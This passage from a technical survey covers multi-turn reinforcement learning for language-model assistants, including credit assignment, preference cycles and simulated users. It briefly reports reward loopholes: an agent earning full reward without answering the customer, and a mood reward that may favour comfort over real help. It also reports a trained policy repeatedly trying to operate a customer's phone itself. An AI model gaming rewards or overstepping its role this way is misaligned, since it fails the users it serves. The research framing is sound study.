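where M is the largest size a Q-value can have. The proof assumes exact Q-values and a separate probability for every response in every state, so it doesn't cover neural networks. The bound is also very loose. With ten turns, β = 0.01 and M = 1, it is 64 after 50,000 iterations, the number of training steps in the experiments. Another of their results already places the untrained reference within 50 of the equilibrium. The theorem thus establishes where the algorithm eventually ends up, but not that a run of realistic length gets close.

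### When preferences form a cycle

A scalar reward ranks all conversations in a single order, but a group's preferences may not fit one. In *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025) note that averaged human preferences are usually non-transitive, which can happen even if each individual's preferences are consistent.

Suppose a teacher can give a lesson as a lecture, a story or a hands-on activity. A third of raters prefer the lecture, then the story, then the activity. Another third prefer the story, then the activity, then the lecture. The remaining third prefer the activity, then the lecture, then the story. Two thirds of raters then prefer the lecture to the story, two thirds prefer the story to the activity, and two thirds prefer the activity to the lecture.

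If the training data contains each pair equally often, all three lessons get the same Bradley–Terry score, so changing the policy can't increase its reward. Suppose the policy gives a lecture 80% of the time and each of the other two lessons 10% of the time. A teacher who always used the activity would be preferred to this policy in 62% of comparisons, but both would get the same reward.

In practice, the pairs come from the policy's own lessons, so only 2% of random pairs compare a story with an activity, while 16% compare a lecture with a story and 16% compare a lecture with an activity. With these proportions, the fitted scores are 0.48 for the activity, 0 for the lecture and −0.48 for the story.

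| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Activity over lecture | 67% | 62% |
| Lecture over story | 67% | 62% |
| Story over activity | 67% | 28% |

With a small KL penalty, a policy that fully optimised this reward would use the activity almost every time, and it would lose two thirds of comparisons against a teacher who always told a story.

MTPO reacts to this because its opponent changes along with the policy. The activity does well as long as most of the opponent's lessons are lectures. As activities become more common, stories win more often and their Q-values rise. With a small penalty, the equilibrium is close to choosing each type of lesson a third of the time, and no other policy beats that mix more than about half the time. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, 2024) likewise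 shows that learning from general preferences is strictly more general than learning from a reward.

But an equilibrium doesn't necessarily satisfy people. Choosing a lesson at random gives each of these groups its favourite only a third of the time. If students differ in the same way, a better teacher would find out what each one prefers. Learning to do this requires labels that reflect whether the lesson suited the student who received it.

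### Education Dialogue

To test both methods, Shani and colleagues built an environment in which a simulated teacher gives a lesson to a simulated student. Gemini Ultra, then Google's largest model, wrote both sides of each initial lesson at once. Its prompt specified a topic, such as photosynthesis or irony, and each character's preferred style and reaction to other styles. For example, the student might become rude or anxious, and the teacher might adapt or blame the student. The teacher didn't know the student's preference in advance.

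The researchers fine-tuned two T5 models on these lessons, one as the teacher and one as the student. T5 is an older family of Google language models, and the experiments used versions with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The two models then held new conversations, and Gemini chose the better conversation in each pair. The researchers instructed Gemini to favor clear, enthusiastic teaching and a student who felt free to ask questions and disagree. They explicitly told it to consider more than whether the student understood the topic, so the preferences mostly concern how the lesson was conducted.

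The researchers also built two single-turn baselines. Both start from two alternative teacher responses at the same turn and differ in how Gemini labels them:

- For "single-turn-reward", Gemini reads the conversation so far and predicts which response would lead to a better interaction.
- For "single-turn-value", the simulated teacher and student continue the lesson from each response, and Gemini compares the finished conversations.

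They trained one policy on each set of labels with ordinary RLHF and another with Nash-MD, a single-turn method that MTPO-τ extends to conversations. These are the win rates when Gemini Ultra judged 1,000 conversations per comparison, with single-turn-reward as the single-turn baseline:

| Comparison | 770M | 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn RLHF over supervised fine-tuning | 79.4% | 70.5% |
| Multi-turn RLHF over single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
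| MTPO-τ over single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| MTPO-τ over multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

The paper's table gives 6.9% for the reverse of the 95.1% comparison. The two should add up to 100%, so one of them is slightly wrong, but the error hardly matters when the difference is so large. The 54.8% win rate is less certain, because the same win rate varied by about six points between training runs in a separate comparison with Flan-T5 XL as the judge. At 770 million parameters, multi-turn RLHF may therefore have been no better than single-turn RLHF.

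The margins were smaller with Flan-T5 XL as the judge. MTPO-τ beat single-turn RLHF 64.6% of the time and multi-turn RLHF 58.8%. The training preferences came from Gemini, so the larger margins with Gemini as the judge may partly reflect preferences particular to that model.

The Flan-T5 comparison also included the single-turn-value baseline, whose labels came from complete simulated lessons, much as CollabLLM uses simulated continuations. RLHF on these labels was no better than RLHF on Gemini's predictions, winning 48.5% of the time, and it lost to multi-turn RLHF 59.2% of the time. Shani and colleagues suggest that such labels become outdated because they estimate how well a response works if the original policy finishes the lesson, but the policy changes during training. CollabLLM's later rounds of training reduced this problem by generating new conversations with the current policy.

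Learning directly from preferences didn't always help. Among the policies trained on single-turn-reward labels, RLHF beat Nash-MD 62.8% of the time. The researchers think this happened because the turn-level preference model was inaccurate, and Nash-MD moved closer to that model's equilibrium while RLHF stayed nearer the reference policy.

The results also don't show that cycles explain MTPO's advantage. The researchers didn't report how often Gemini's preferences formed cycles, and MTPO differs from multi-turn RLHF in other ways too. Its preference model takes both conversations as input together, and MTPO always compares the current policy with itself.

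### Car Dealer

An experiment with a known reward helps separate these explanations. In Car Dealer, a task from an existing collection called LMRL-Gym, the policy plays a dealer who tries to sell a car to a simulated customer for as much as possible. Flan-T5 extracts the sale price from the transcript, and the price is the reward. To create preferences, Shani and colleagues put the prices of two conversations into the Bradley–Terry formula. All policies were T5 models with 770 million parameters, and the results are averages over five training runs:

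| Training signal | Method | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| True sale price | Reinforcement learning | 58.4 |
| Preferences computed from the true prices during training | MTPO | 57.1 |
| Reward model fitted to preference data | Multi-turn RLHF | 53.2 |
| Preference model fitted to preference data | MTPO | 58.6 |

MTPO with a learned preference model matched reinforcement learning trained on the price itself. The two results differed by 0.2, which is within the margin of error of 0.3 on each. This is impressive because a preference shows only which sale was probably better, not by how much.

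The preferences in this task come from a price, so they can't form cycles. The Bradley–Terry assumption holds exactly, yet multi-turn RLHF was still more than five points behind MTPO. Cycles therefore can't explain the gap. Perhaps it comes from errors in the learned reward that grow as the policy moves away from the conversations in its training data. MTPO also did better with a learned preference model than with exact preferences, which is strange and suggests that differences of a point or so depend on details of the training.

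### How far the results carry over

The evidence for conversation-level preferences comes from small models trained and tested with the same simulated student, so a teacher could have adapted to that particular student. Gemini wrote the original lessons, supplied the preferences and judged the results, and no human rated any of the conversations. Shani and colleagues argue that their aim was to match Gemini's preferences, so human ratings would be only a proxy. This is reasonable for a test of the algorithm, but it doesn't show whether a real student would prefer the resulting teacher.

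The starting point was also unusually easy to improve. Gemini's prompt gave the teacher only a small chance of success, and many of the teachers it described were stubborn or hostile. In one sample lesson, the teacher tells a struggling student that the difficulty is their own fault. Supervised fine-tuning taught the policy to imitate such lessons, so reinforcement learning could improve it a lot just by making the teacher polite.

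*Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) later used the same environment but gave each simulated student one of two learning styles. The teacher, trained with multi-turn RLHF, didn't learn to find out which style the student preferred. A classifier that read the conversations could guess the style better than chance mainly because students sometimes mentioned it themselves.

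Wan and colleagues then added a reward at each turn for making the student's style easier to predict. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the best version's teaching more personalised than the original method's in 74% of comparisons and better overall in 57.5%. Wan and colleagues attribute the original result partly to a reward model that scored every lesson without information about the student's style. Feedback on a whole conversation can credit a teacher for asking about the student, but only if the rater considers the student's needs.

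Tests on larger models give mixed support to whole-conversation feedback. Wu, Viano and colleagues argue for preferences at every turn because such preferences give the model more information about where it went right or wrong. They trained Mistral-7B, and GPT-4o mini rated the resulting conversations from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 6.22. DPO with preferences between complete conversations reached 6.36 after one round but fell to 5.39 after three. SPPO, which doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model, reached 6.58 with the same kind of feedback. Their own game-based method, OMPO, reached 6.78 using preferences at each turn.

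These scores seem to contradict Shani and colleagues' results, but the algorithms differ as well as the feedback. A more direct test used Wu, Viano and colleagues' other method, MPO, and estimated each response's value either from the rest of the conversation or from the current turn alone. Including later turns helped slightly in the first two rounds and made almost no difference by the third. Looking ahead helps only if a response affects later turns, and the responses in these conversations may have had little effect on them.

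*Expectation Confirmation Preference Optimization for Multi-Turn Conversational Recommendation Agent* (2025) compares training methods for chatbots that recommend products or other items. Methods that learned from whole conversations also improved the policy only a little, using 1,000 sampled conversations. A method that identified preferences at individual turns did better with 500. However, two other turn-level methods, which simulated several branches of each conversation, made the policy worse.

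*Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn methods, describes a further difficulty in applying DPO to whole conversations. The normalising term Z cancels when DPO compares two responses to one prompt, but not when it compares two conversations, because they pass through different states after the first response. Methods that adapt DPO to this case have improved results in mathematics, where one 7-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K rose from 77.5% to 83.9%.

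Negotiation is a better test of long-term consequences. Jiang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in six simulated negotiations, using the value of the final deal as the reward. In five of the six, a version that learned from each turn's immediate reward did worse than one that learned from the eventual outcome. In a game about dividing books, hats and balls, for example, the first version's average return was 0.58 and the second's was 0.70. This supports the idea that training should account for later turns, but the study did not use preferences. None of these later studies tested MTPO itself on a larger model.

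## Assigning credit to individual responses within a conversation

When a whole conversation gets one score, the training algorithm still has to determine which responses to make more likely. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A conversation that ends well can contain a wrong answer that the assistant later corrected, and several good responses can come before a bad ending. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models from January 2024 to July 2026.

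Shani and colleagues used a value network to evaluate each turn. Many later methods are designed to work without one, as GRPO does for single responses.

### Two endings from the same turn

Gao and colleagues call their method REFUEL. It estimates what a response contributed by replacing it and seeing how the conversation turns out. Each training example takes five steps:

1. The program picks an opening request, a conversation length H of up to five turns, and a turn h within that length, all at random.
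2. The current policy talks with a simulated user for H turns.
3. The program goes back to turn h, keeps everything up to the user's latest message, and has the policy write a second response.
4. The policy and the simulated user continue from the second response to turn H.
5. A reward model scores both complete conversations.

Returning to turn h is easy with language models because the transcript up to that turn can serve as the prompt. The simulated user in the main experiment also saw only the transcript, so both continuations started from the same situation. A real person would remember the first response, so this step needs a simulated user.

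The two conversations are identical before turn h, so the difference between their final rewards estimates the difference between the two responses' Q-values. Any single estimate is noisy because one continuation may go well by luck, but the estimates are correct on average. Zhang proves a general version of this result, which requires both branches to start from the same state and use the same continuation policy, length and reward.

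### Deriving the loss

In each round, REFUEL looks for a policy π that gives responses with high Q-values without moving far from the current policy π_t:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y_h \sim \pi}\big[Q_h^{\pi_t}(s_h, y_h)\big] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)$$

A larger η allows bigger changes. The solution has the same form as the one DPO starts from, with the Q-value in place of the reward and the current policy in place of the fixed reference:

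$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_t(y \mid s)\,e^{\,\eta Q(s, y)}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$Q(s, y) = \frac{1}{\eta}\Big[\log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid s)}{\pi_t(y \mid s)} + \log Z(s)\Big]$$

The two responses y and y′ answer the same message after the same history, so the partition function Z(s) is the same for both and cancels when one equation is subtracted from the other, as it does in DPO. This is why REFUEL returns to a shared turn. The later responses affect the rewards, but only the two responses at turn h appear in the log-ratios.

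Replacing the unknown Q-values with the final rewards of the two conversations, c and c′, gives the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \Big(\frac{1}{\eta}\Big[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid s)}{\pi_t(y \mid s)} - \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid s)}{\pi_t(y' \mid s)}\Big] - \big[r(c) - r(c')\big]\Big)^2$$

This is an ordinary regression. Predicting the mean minimises the average squared error, so with enough data the noise in individual rewards averages out.

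Suppose η is 1 and the two conversations score 0.8 and 0.3. The difference in log-ratios should then be 0.5, so the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's should grow by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65.

| Stage of training | Change in probability of first response | Change in probability of second response | Difference in log-ratios | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | None | 0 | 0.250 |
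| Partway | +20% | −10% | 0.29 | 0.045 |
| On target | +28% | −22% | 0.50 | 0.000 |
| Too far | +50% | −50% | 1.10 | 0.358 |

DPO's loss would keep falling in the last row, because DPO uses only which response won and always favors a wider gap. REFUEL's loss rises because it also uses the size of the difference in reward, so the reward model's scores have to be meaningful as amounts, not just as a ranking.

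The right η depends on the range of those scores. Gao and colleagues used the scores without rescaling and set η to 100 in the first round and 10 in the second. When η is 100 and two responses differ in reward by 0.01, training aims to raise the probability of the higher-scoring response relative to the other by a factor of 2.7.

The REFUEL paper also proves that the method can eventually do about as well as any policy whose conversations and responses its training data covers, with a gap that depends on the regression error. The guarantee improves with the number of training rounds, and the main experiment had only two, so it is little help in predicting how well that experiment should have gone.

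### Results with a simulated user

Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations that began with requests from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning tasks. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct played the user. It was shown the dialogue and prompted for its next question, so it had no hidden goal. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's conversations with the original 8B model's on 500 test requests.

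REFUEL's win rate rose from 55.2% at the first turn to 58.6% at the fifth, while that of the 70B model, tested in the assistant's role, fell from 70.4% to 55.4%. The 70B model still had the higher average, at 61.2% compared with REFUEL's 56.6%. Each win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the 70B model's decline is clear, but REFUEL's rise and its lead at the fifth turn could be due to chance. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a newer release the same size as REFUEL's model, averaged 55.4% without this training.

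REFUEL differs from single-turn training in two ways. The current policy generates the earlier responses in each conversation, which reduces covariate shift, and the reward for a response reflects later turns. Gao and colleagues' baselines help separate these effects. The table shows the baselines trained with REBEL, their earlier single-turn method, because its loss has the same form as REFUEL's.

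| Earlier responses written by | Response that is trained | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models, in stored conversations | Last one only | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Current policy | Last one only | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Other models, in stored conversations | Any, with later turns included | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| Current policy (REFUEL) | Any, with later turns included | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

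On average, each change added about 2.7 points, and both together added 5.1. The two changes also helped with DPO and a third algorithm, RLOO, so the gains are less likely to be flukes. At the fifth turn, using the current policy's own responses for the earlier turns raised the win rate by 9.4 points, and including later turns then added only 0.8.

But part of that 9.4 points may not be due to covariate shift. Of the stored conversations, 54% had a single turn and only 3% had five, while the simulated ones were spread evenly over the five lengths. The policies trained on simulated conversations therefore saw far more long ones. They were also trained with the same simulated user that was used in the test. A cleaner comparison would have matched the lengths and tested with a different user.

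Gao and colleagues left PPO out of their experiment, including the multi-turn version that Shani and colleagues used, because of its memory demands. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether REFUEL assigns credit better than a value network does.

GPT-4's preferences also don't measure whether the answers were correct. Gao and colleagues observe that REFUEL's responses were more concise and built on earlier turns, while other policies tended to redo their calculations each time. But in one of the paper's examples, about tiling a floor, REFUEL's policy begins by incorrectly converting 7 m 77 cm to 877 cm instead of 777 cm.

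### Questions fixed in advance

In a second experiment, nobody played the user. The policy answered a sequence of questions that people had asked in existing conversations, and the next question was the same whatever the policy said. These are the win rates against the original 8B model, judged over the whole conversation:

| Method | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | UltraInteract |
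|---|---|---|
| REBEL, stored conversations, last response | 79.6% | 70.4% |
| REBEL, current policy, last response | 80.2% | 73.4% |
| REBEL, stored conversations, any response | 78.6% | 34.4% |
| REFUEL | 82.8% | 79.6% |

REFUEL did best on both datasets, although its lead on Anthropic's data was small. Including later turns helped only when the earlier responses came from the current policy. With stored conversations, including them hurt performance, and on UltraInteract the trained policy lost to the original model about two thirds of the time. The same thing happened with RLOO, which had a win rate of 33.3%, so the problem probably wasn't specific to REBEL's loss.

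The fixed questions came from people, which avoids one weakness of the main experiment. But the policy can't learn from them how its responses affect the user, which is much of the purpose of multi-turn training. If the policy asks a clarifying question, the next message is the same as if it hadn't. Looking ahead can still help, because each response becomes part of the context for the policy's later ones.

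### One advantage for the whole conversation

REFUEL uses two conversations to learn about one turn. Comparing alternatives at every turn would mean branching again from each branch. *MICA* (2026), which trains models for emotional support, points out that the number of conversations would then grow exponentially with their length.

Applying GRPO to conversations is simpler. GRPO samples several complete conversations from the same starting point and calculates an advantage for each one by comparing its reward with the others'. The standard version assigns that advantage to every response in the conversation.

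The update covers only the tokens that the policy wrote. *MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which trains customer-service agents, leaves users' messages and tool-call results out of the loss, just as supervised fine-tuning usually leaves out the prompt.

Suppose a customer wants to change a flight, and the policy holds four conversations about it. Each conversation gets a reward of 1 if the right change is in the airline's database at the end.

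| Conversation | First response | Second response | Third response | Reward | Advantage of every response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Asks for the new date | Quotes the wrong fee | Corrects the fee and changes the flight | 1 | +1 |
| B | Asks for the new date | Quotes the right fee | Changes the flight | 1 | +1 |
| C | Asks for the new date | Quotes the right fee | Changes the wrong booking | 0 | −1 |
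| D | Asks for the new date | Quotes the wrong fee | Insists the fee is right | 0 | −1 |

The wrong fee in A gets the same advantage as the correct fee in B, so training makes both more likely. C's correct fee becomes less likely because of a mistake one turn later. Over the four conversations, the advantages for each fee add up to zero, so the group provides no evidence about which fee to quote.

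Over many more conversations, the right fee would receive more credit on average if it led to success more often. So shared advantages make learning slow and noisy, but they don't push the policy in the wrong direction on average. The noise gets worse as conversations get longer. Zhang estimates that in a task with 100 turns, the signal for each action is roughly 100 times weaker relative to the noise than in a single-turn task.

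### What UserRL found

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested in *UserRL* whether giving each turn its own signal improves on this. They built eight environments, or "gyms", in which a policy has to work with a simulated user. In one, the policy books travel for someone whose preferences it has to discover, and in another it guesses what the user is thinking of. Most gyms can give a reward after any turn that makes progress.

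Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters were trained on five of the environments, using eight conversations per task and up to 16 turns in each. Qwen3-32B played the user during training, and GPT-4o played the user during testing. Before reinforcement learning, the models went through supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4o's conversations. Without this step, reinforcement learning levelled off early.

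Training collapsed when each turn's signal was its own raw reward. A good question in the guessing game gets no reward itself, even if it rules out half of the possible answers, so most useful turns had a reward of zero. The researchers therefore compared a signal shared across turns with two alternatives. "Reward-to-go" credits a turn with the rewards that come after it, with later rewards counting for less. "Exponential mapping" rescales each turn's reward so that even a turn with no reward gets some credit. They also tried scoring the whole conversation either by adding up its rewards or by discounting the later ones.

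| Signal for each turn | Score for the conversation | Average, 4B | Average, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all turns | Sum of rewards | 0.466 | 0.508 |
| Same for all turns | Late rewards discounted | 0.527 | 0.565 |
| Exponential mapping | Late rewards discounted | 0.515 | 0.534 |
| Reward-to-go | Late rewards discounted | 0.490 | 0.554 |

Discounting late rewards raised the average by about 0.06 for both models. Giving turns different signals lowered the average slightly in all four cases. Qian and colleagues blame the simple formulas rather than turn-level credit itself, because exponential mapping gives a clever question and an irrelevant one the same credit if neither earns a reward, and reward-to-go gives more credit to turns just before a reward even when the decisive step came much earlier.

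The best 8B policy scored higher on average than GPT-4o (0.445) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.470), mainly because of tasks like those it had trained on. In the guessing game, one of the three environments kept out of training, it scored 0.56 and GPT-4o scored 0.85. The trained policies did better when people replaced the simulated user in two of the environments, apparently because people gave fuller hints than GPT-4o's one-word answers.

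### The user's next message as feedback

Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, use the user's reply as the signal for each turn. If a customer objects to a fee, the response that quoted it was probably worse than one the customer accepted. Their method, feedback-aware credit assignment (FACA), adds this evidence to the GRPO advantage.

The simulated user writes a private label along with each message, which the policy never sees. FACA turns the label into a score for everything the assistant did since the user's previous message, including tool calls:

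- +1 if the user confirms something, provides a requested fact or ends the conversation satisfied
- 0 if the user is vague or the label is invalid
- −1 if the user asks for an explanation, challenges a proposal or changes their mind

The program then compares this score with those at the same point in the other conversations of the group. After subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, it adds half of the result to the conversation's advantage. For the second responses in the flight example, this gives:

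| Conversation | Second response | GRPO advantage | User's reaction | FACA advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong fee | +1 | Challenges it (−1) | +0.5 |
| B | Right fee | +1 | Confirms (+1) | +1.5 |
| C | Right fee | −1 | Confirms (+1) | −0.5 |
| D | Wrong fee | −1 | Challenges it (−1) | −1.5 |

The right fee now has an average advantage of +0.5 and the wrong one −0.5, so the group shows which is better. Training still reinforces the mistake in A, though only a third as strongly as the correct answer in B.

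FACA also helps when every conversation in a group succeeds or every one fails, which leaves GRPO with no differences to learn from. This happened in 39% of groups when training the 8B policy and 31% when training the 14B policy.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that use tools. They tested the policies on nine sets of tasks from τ-bench and its successors. The comparison was a GRPO policy with the same starting point, simulated user and training data, and each figure is an average over three training runs:

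| Share of tasks completed | 8B, GRPO | 8B, FACA | 14B, GRPO | 14B, FACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine sets | 34.7% | 40.6% | 42.5% | 52.7% |
| Telecom, τ²-bench | 30.7% | 41.2% | 26.3% | 83.6% |
| Telecom, τ³-bench | 29.8% | 53.5% | 50.6% | 82.7% |
| Retail, τ-bench | 52.2% | 43.8% | 58.3% | 56.5% |
| Retail, τ²-bench | 46.5% | 54.4% | 69.0% | 62.3% |

FACA's average was higher in every pair of runs, but most of the gain came from the two telecom sets. The average gain over the other seven sets was 2.7 points for the 8B policy and 0.4 for the 14B policy.

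Telecom tasks suit the method because customers change settings on their own phones and report what happened, so the next message often shows whether an instruction worked. In a retail task, the important action may be a database update that the customer can't check. The telecom gains may also reflect the GRPO policy's habit of trying to operate the customer's phone itself. In one run of the 14B policies, 73 of the 114 τ²-bench telecom tasks were solved by FACA but not by GRPO. In 68 of these, the GRPO policy had reached the test's error limit, and in the case printed in full, it had repeatedly tried to operate the phone.

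The researchers also tested whether the content and timing of the reactions mattered, using one run of the 8B policy for each condition. Correct reactions gave an average of 39.4%, compared with 34.7% without reactions. Random reactions gave 32.7%, and moving each reaction by one turn gave 33.9%. Reversing the sign of the reactions lowered the average to 15.1%. The gain therefore didn't come only from varying the advantage within a conversation.

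A reaction is still an imperfect guide to quality. A customer may challenge a correct refusal, or change their mind for reasons unrelated to the assistant. A policy also earns +1 whenever the user supplies a fact it requested, even if it didn't need to ask. Zhao, Wen and colleagues acknowledged these problems and kept the weight of the reactions at one half so that the final outcome would usually dominate. Real users don't label their messages, so using FACA with them would require inferring the reaction from the text, which the researchers haven't tested.

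### Other turn-level signals

*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a response for getting information that the policy goes on to use. After the user replies, the program computes the probability of the policy's next response twice, once with the reply in the context and once with a placeholder instead. The reward for the response that drew out the reply is the average increase in log-probability per token when the real reply is present. A question about travel dates earns a large reward if the next step is a search for those dates, even if the booking later fails. The method gives this reward more weight when the conversations in a group have similar outcomes. *InfoPO* reports results 14% to 16% better than those of GRPO-based methods.

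They also prove that a policy needs a minimum amount of such information to succeed. If a user could have any of four equally likely intentions, a policy that always finds the right one must gain at least log 4, or about 1.39, over the conversation. But the proof doesn't show that gaining this much information is enough to succeed. An irrelevant remark that changes the subject could also change the next response a lot.

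In *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) learn how to divide credit among turns from final outcomes alone. They train another language model so that its log-ratios against a reference model, summed over a conversation, predict the conversation's outcome. The sum for each turn determines its share of the final reward. For example, if three turns have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their shares are 67%, 24% and 9% at the simplest setting. They report that this works better than a shared reward for training in mathematics tutoring, writing and medical consultations. But if a conversation's reward is 0, every turn receives 0, so this version can't credit good responses in a conversation that failed completely.

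The simulated user's internal state is another possible source of feedback on individual replies. *EIBench* (2026), a test of emotional conversations, has a simulator that updates the user's mood after every reply, and its training method rewards replies that improve that mood. This could favour replies that comfort the user over replies that address the cause of their distress.

These signals are proxies for what a response contributed. Zhang recommends checking them against restarts like REFUEL's, where the same conversation continues from two different responses. This would be feasible on a small sample even if training on restarts at every turn is not.

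### Task success in place of human preference

REFUEL's reward model scores conversations for general quality, as InstructGPT's did for single responses. Most of the later methods train on whether the policy completed a task. In *MUA-RL*, the reward is 1 if the agent does what the customer asked while following the company's rules, and 0 otherwise. FACA likewise bases its final reward on the state of the database or other environment, and UserRL checks travel bookings against the correct choice.

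Zhao, Wang and colleagues argue that this leaves the agent free to reach the goal in its own way and gives it less opportunity to exploit the reward, but the result depends on what the check covers. The original τ-bench tasks also required agents to tell customers facts such as how many items of clothing were in stock. The researchers dropped this requirement in training because it interfered with learning to use the tools, so their agent could earn full reward for a correct database without ever answering the customer's question.

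Some rewards that appear to measure task success still rely on a model's judgment. In UserRL's persuasion environment, the policy earns reward when the simulated user says it has changed its mind about a controversial claim. In another UserRL environment, a language model decides which of the user's unstated requirements the policy's question addressed. For open-ended writing and advice, there is usually no database to check at the end of the conversation.

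## How simulated users are built and how well they stand in for people

Developers usually build simulated users either by prompting an ordinary assistant model to act as a user or by training a model on messages that real people wrote to chatbots. If a simulated user is easier to help than real people, a policy trained with it can learn habits that work only in simulation.

### Prompting an assistant model to act as a user

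A role-played simulator is an assistant model with a long prompt telling it to act as a user. CollabLLM's prompt is typical, and *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) reused its wording. The prompt tells the model to make vague requests and occasional mistakes, and it includes the conversation so far and a goal that the assistant can't see. Before each message, the model summarises the assistant's current answer and writes out what the user might be thinking, but the assistant receives only the message. The model ends the conversation with an agreed signal when it judges that the goal has been met or that the assistant can't help.

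Developers can also add a persona that describes how the simulated user behaves. One of Suh and colleagues' personas is impatient and may reply "just guess" to a clarifying question. Another misspells about one word in five, and a third asks about things the assistant can't know, such as what a colleague would think.

This method needs no human data, and the model can follow a complicated goal. But developers trained the model to be a clear, thorough and cooperative assistant, and it keeps those habits when it plays the user. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that better assistants made worse user simulators.

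### Training a model on users' messages

Naous and colleagues trained their own simulator, UserLM, on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They used ordinary supervised fine-tuning but trained the model to predict the user's messages instead of the assistant's.

In one WildChat conversation, a user asks for a web page as a PDF and the assistant lists the steps. The user writes "Can you do that for me?", the assistant apologises that it can't, and the user leaves. From this conversation, the simulator learns to produce the opening request, the follow-up, and a special token that marks the end of the conversation. The assistant's messages serve only as context.

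The simulator also needs a goal so that developers can direct it towards a task. Naous and colleagues used GPT-4o to summarise what the user wanted in each conversation. They left out the details because they had found that a simulator given a fully detailed goal mostly repeated it back. They trained on 343,951 conversations and got better results when they started from a pretrained model than from one already trained as an assistant.

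The 8-billion-parameter UserLM predicted real users' messages much better than prompted models did. On PRISM, a separate collection of conversations, its perplexity was 7.4, compared with 36.3 for Llama 3 8B Instruct. A perplexity of 7.4 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens each time. UserLM's opening messages were also about as varied as real ones, while GPT-4o's were less varied.

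### The same request with each simulator

Suppose both simulators have the same goal: to get a two-minute speech for a retiring colleague who loves fishing.

The role-played simulator might open with two complete sentences that mention the occasion, the fishing and the time limit. If the assistant asks about tone, the simulator says that something warm and light-hearted would be ideal. It thanks the assistant for the draft, asks for a small improvement, and may keep chatting after its request has been met.

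The fine-tuned simulator might open with "retirement speech for coworker". When the assistant sends a full page, it replies "shorter". It then mentions the fishing, ignores a question about tone, and leaves without giving the time limit. Training only with the first user does little to teach an assistant how to handle the second.

The example is invented, but Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) measured some of these differences in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*. In real conversations, people gave 56% of the details of their task in the first message, while two prompted models gave 70% to 77%. People used a median of 34 words per detail, and prompted models used 77 to 190. Among the fine-tuned simulators, UserLM conveyed only 64% of the details over a whole conversation, compared with 96% for people.

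The choice of simulator can greatly change how capable an assistant appears. When Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o help simulated users with coding and mathematics problems, it succeeded 74.6% of the time with a role-played user and 57.4% with UserLM. They consider the lower figure more realistic, but it could be too low, because an assistant can't solve a problem that the user hasn't fully described.

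*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated users with real people in customer service. A GPT-5.5 agent completed 63.6% of τ-bench tasks with real people and 82.4% to 84.4% when three leading commercial models played the customer. With two small Qwen models that had no user training, its completion rate was about 15 points lower than with people. Every simulator trained to act as a user gave a result within 10.3 points of the human one, so training helped, but an error of that size could still hide a real difference between two agents.

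### An experiment that changed only the simulator

Suh and colleagues tested whether training against a more realistic simulated user produces a better assistant. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each with a different simulated user, and kept everything else the same. All the simulated users came from one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which they either prompted or fine-tuned on 268,636 WildChat conversations.

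Each training conversation had at most five user messages. Two other language models then read the conversation and the user's goal, and rated the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. The average rating was the reward for GRPO. A full run used about 100,000 simulated conversations.

The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each participant took at least five turns. At each turn, they saw responses from two assistants side by side, chose one, explained the choice, and continued from there. Ties counted as half a win for each assistant.

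| Comparison | Win rate of the first | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-played user, against starting model | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user, against starting model | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user, against trained with role-played user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-played user thus made no detectable difference to people, while training with the fine-tuned user produced a modest but clear improvement. Participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user as more personal and attentive to context, though some found its responses too long. They liked the thoroughness of the assistant trained with the role-played user but often found its responses stiff and full of bullet points.

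This is the most direct evidence so far on which kind of simulator helps real people. However, conversations with the fine-tuned simulator opened with a real person's message from WildChat, while the role-played simulator in the human study wrote its own opening. Some of the difference in results could therefore come from training on real requests. The researchers also appear to have trained each assistant only once, and their confidence intervals don't cover the variation between training runs.

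### Real openings, personas and larger simulators

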